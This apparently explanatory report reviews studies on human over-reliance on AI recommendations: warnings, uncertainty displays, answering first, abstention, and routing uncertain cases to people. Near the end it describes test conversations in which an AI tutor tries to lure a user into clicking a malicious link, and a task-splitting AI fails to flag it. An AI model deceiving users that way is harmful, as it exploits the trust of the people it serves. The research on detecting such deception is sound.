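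Suppose reviewers using the 80 percent AI accept 95 percent of its right recommendations and 70 percent of its wrong ones, and a warning on the screen lowers those rates to 85 and 50 percent. Over-reliance falls by 20 percentage points and under-reliance rises by only 10, but team accuracy drops from 82 to 78 percent, because in every 100 documents the reviewers reject four more wrong recommendations and eight more right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

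The reviewers haven't become better at spotting errors either, although the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations has grown from 25 to 35 points. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's skill from their general readiness to say yes. The theory assumes that each recommendation raises some amount of doubt, and that the reviewer rejects it if the doubt is above a certain level. In its standard form, the doubts about right and wrong recommendations follow two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for the wrong ones. If the reviewers in the example lower their level until they accept only 85 percent of the right recommendations, they will accept about 47 percent of the wrong ones with no change in skill. They actually accept 50 percent, so greater strictness explains the whole increase in the gap.

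### General and specific warnings

A notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt. It can help reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones only by prompting them to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle false information from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false statements.

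Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most of the studies measure only reliance, so when a warning fails, it is hard to know whether people ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check it, or checked it and missed the error.

Longer warnings can lower trust without making people feel better able to judge when to rely on AI. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health information. Some of their 500 participants saw cards specific to health, and some also saw explanations of how the models produce errors. The cards lowered trust by nearly half a standard deviation, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. On average, the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI,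 though those who knew more about AI did gain confidence. The experiment measured attitudes, not decisions, so it can't show whether anyone would have rejected more wrong advice.

Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising, though there is less evidence for them. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read about the kinds of case an AI tended to get wrong. This helped them catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. A bank could tell its staff that the software is right on only half of blurred scans, so that they use their own judgement on those. An overall accuracy figure can stop people from following a very poor AI, as in the game-show experiment, but it is less useful for deciding when to rely on the AI because it applies equally to every recommendation.

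### Wording, highlights and confidence scores

A system can also express doubt about individual answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model when it was wrong if its answers began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. A system that began every answer this way would only be giving a general warning, so the wording can point reviewers to errors only if the system uses it more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

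Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups each saw one display: a single percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no sign of uncertainty. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw percentages for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, so a display meant to encourage caution seems to have replaced some of their checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

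One problem with shaded words is that the shading shows how predictable a word was to the model, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model might give similar probabilities to "looks genuine" and "appears genuine" when describing a signature, though the choice makes no difference to the reviewer. It could also give a high probability to the wrong payment date.

A confidence score for the whole recommendation is easier to interpret. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested one in an experiment where 108 people made decisions about meals for managing diabetes. The AI was right on 77.5 percent of the questions. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of additional support.

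The AI's suggestions raised participants' accuracy from about 65 to 68 percent, well below what they would have scored by following all of them. Participants corrected 42 percent of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and gave up 46 percent of their right answers when it was wrong. As in the skin cancer experiment, they showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad.

Accuracy then rose significantly for people who saw confidence levels, but not for people who answered questions designed to make them reflect on the AI's suggestion. But Chen and colleagues had only 18 people in each group, and the final answer was everyone's third attempt at the same question. They also don't report whether confidence levels helped people reject wrong suggestions. Participants were so much less accurate than the AI that accepting more of its suggestions, right or wrong, would also have raised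 their accuracy.

### Answering first or waiting

Another approach is to slow the reviewer down by showing the AI's verdict after a delay, or only once the reviewer has entered their own. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. In the best-known test, a 2021 study of decisions about nutrition, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported less over-reliance. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing takes effort, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) observes that people tend to rate measures that encourage deliberation less favourably.

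Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's recommendation have an opinion of their own to compare with it, but they still have to work out which of the two is right. Participants in the skin cancer experiment answered first and still couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Answering first can also cancel out the time the AI saves. The law students who reviewed default judgments worked about a quarter faster with the AI's help. They could hardly have done so if they had first had to complete each review without it.

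### Three measures compared

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three measures with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering alone, they saw advice from a language model and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was equally likely to be right or wrong, and the estimates for the jars ranged from much too low to much too high.

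A control group saw advice that gave an answer and an explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it. This reasoning still argued for one answer, unlike the evidence shown without a verdict in the fact-checking experiment.

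The table shows results for LSAT questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The last column applies these results to the reviewer described earlier, who working alone is right on 70 percent of documents, and who uses an AI that is right on 80 percent.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Projected team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66 percent | 44 percent | 78 percent |
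| Reminder to verify | 71 percent | 56 percent | 81 percent |
| Highlighted words | 52 percent | 62 percent | 77 percent |
| Answer left unstated | 58 percent | 63 percent | 79 percent |

Highlighting mostly made people less willing to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. The highlighting group followed 52 percent of the right advice and 38 percent of the wrong advice. Signal detection theory predicts that the control group would have followed about 42 percent of the wrong advice if it had become equally strict. Leaving the answer unstated did somewhat better, with people following 37 percent of the wrong advice compared with a prediction of 48 percent, but the improvement in their ability to tell right advice from wrong was not statistically significant.

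Bo and colleagues' main measure divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and only the reminder improved it significantly. This ratio can rise just because people become more reluctant to follow any advice. In the example at the start of this section, it rises from 1.36 to 1.70 while team accuracy falls. Greater reluctance doesn't explain the reminder's result, because people who saw the reminder followed slightly more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

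It is surprising that a fixed sentence under every answer would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It might have prompted them to work through the logic again, but it added the least time of the three measures. The evidence is also weak because each person answered only two LSAT questions, the result was barely significant (p = 0.04), and none of the measures significantly changed overall accuracy.

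The reminder didn't significantly help people tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice on the jars. Leaving the answer unstated, so that people had to finish the AI's calculation themselves, made them ignore more of both. They followed 67 percent of the helpful advice, compared with 91 percent in the control group, and rejected 43 percent of the unhelpful advice, compared with 15 percent. Any movement towards the AI's estimate counted as following it. They also took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see constantly, which seems likely for an employee who sees it under every licence.

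### When rejecting takes more work

Requiring reviewers to give a written reason for overruling the AI makes accepting its recommendation the easier option. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. When they marked a figure as wrong, half of them also had to enter the correct one.

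Having to enter corrections made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced engagement and doesn't mention that people who had to enter corrections were slightly more accurate (68 percent against 66). That difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent on the task.

The same changes in behaviour would probably raise accuracy with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. Beck and colleagues scored people on seven tables, and the AI was wrong on four of them. If accuracy stayed the same, acceptance of right figures must have risen by a third more than acceptance of wrong ones, for example by four percentage points compared with three. With an 80 percent AI, those changes would add 3.2 right decisions per 100 documents and lose 0.6. Reviewers would still accept more wrong recommendations,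 which might be unacceptable for forged licences. Requiring the same entry, such as the typed expiry date mentioned earlier, whether the reviewer accepts or rejects would avoid favouring either choice.

The mix of right and wrong figures also affects the experiment's findings about attitudes. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. But rejecting all seven figures would have given a score of 57 percent, compared with 43 percent for accepting them all. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the same scepticism could easily make reviewers less accurate.

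The AI got the first three tables wrong for half the participants and right for the others, but this made no clear difference to how participants treated the later figures. They may have judged each table separately, or they may have had firm views about AI that three examples couldn't change.

A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect either. This may be because the bonus was not tied to individual answers. Pay did improve accuracy in the film-question experiments, where people gained or lost money on every answer. Lack of knowledge may also have limited participants in the bonus experiment more than lack of effort did. They caught 82 percent of figures with wrong digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

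### Withholding doubtful recommendations

Suppose the bank's software gives no verdict on the blurred scans in the earlier example, so the verdicts it does give are right 90 percent of the time. A reviewer who accepts all of those verdicts and judges the blurred scans without the AI's help will be right on 85 percent of all documents, as before, but no longer has to know where the AI is weak. The gain depends on the software withholding the verdicts it is most likely to get wrong.

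When an AI sometimes withholds advice, reviewers might trust it more because it discloses its limits, or less because it leaves them without help. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both. The study analysed 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, first alone and then with an AI's response. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

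| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (115 people) | 38.2 percent | 53.3 percent |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4 percent | 68.1 percent |

The effect differed significantly between people with higher and lower self-ratings, although the fall among those with lower self-ratings could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy when working alone made no detectable difference to the effect.

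Withholding some advice seems to have kept confident people interested in it. Before the AI began withholding advice from one group, confident people whose first answer was wrong accepted advice at similar rates in both groups (61 and 57 percent). Afterwards, the rate was 67 percent in the group whose AI sometimes withheld advice and 41 percent in the group whose AI always gave it.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that judging every piece of advice tires people who already have a firm opinion. Confident people did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about two points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. Each decision had two good options, and on two decisions the AI recommended one to people who had already chosen the other. This may also have made the group that always received advice lose interest,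 but the researchers found no sign that such disagreements explained the result.

The AI's advice in this experiment was never wrong, so the results can't show whether withholding some advice helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Greater acceptance is useful if the remaining recommendations are right 90 percent of the time. But staff who believe the software gives a verdict only when it is sure might look less carefully for the 10 percent that are wrong. The researchers also withheld advice at random, so they didn't test whether an AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

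### Sending uncertain cases to people

An organisation can go further and let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high, so that people see only the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on 952 questions about factual knowledge, long texts and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The AI alone was right on 68.9 percent, and the majority answer from people working unaided was right on 49.9 percent. The best rules for dividing the questions reached 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone that could easily be due to chance.

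People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78 percent accuracy. The AI's confidence also did not reliably identify those questions. In a mixed sample, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 81 percent of the time. For questions about deceptive behaviour, the figure was about 50 percent, no better than chance. A bank could have the same problem with good forgeries if the AI is as confident about them as it is about genuine licences.

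Low AI confidence also doesn't mean a person will do better. On the study's 122 low-confidence questions, the AI was still right more often than unaided individuals (38 percent against 28). Human review made more sense for the low-confidence sentences in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where unaided people were right on about 67 percent and the AI on about 60 percent.

People who receive only the uncertain cases may still need help with them. One form of help in the study was to show the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, those who adopted its suggestion were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those who rejected it. As the earlier comparison with unaided people showed, many of them would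 probably have been wrong anyway. But if reviewers adopted right and wrong verdicts at these same rates with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, they would be right only 69 percent of the time.

The study also tested splitting each question into about nine parts on average. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results. This didn't show the same pattern of helping only when the AI was right, but it didn't improve overall accuracy either. People were right 36 percent of the time on questions the AI got right and 21 percent on those it got wrong, compared with 44 and 19 percent for people working unaided. The paper suggests that people relied less on the AI because they didn't see its answers to the parts, but it also describes a screen that showed them those answers.

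Splitting a task into smaller questions helped most, compared with people working unaided, on questions about long stories, where the AI answered almost all the parts itself. It also helped on questions that combined several facts people could look up separately. It failed completely on conversations in which an AI system might have been deceiving someone. In one, an AI tutor chatting about gardening tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The AI that split the task produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A court could have the same problem if it split the review of a filing into checks of the payment date, the address and the sum owed, because every check might pass without anyone asking whether the documents were fabricated.
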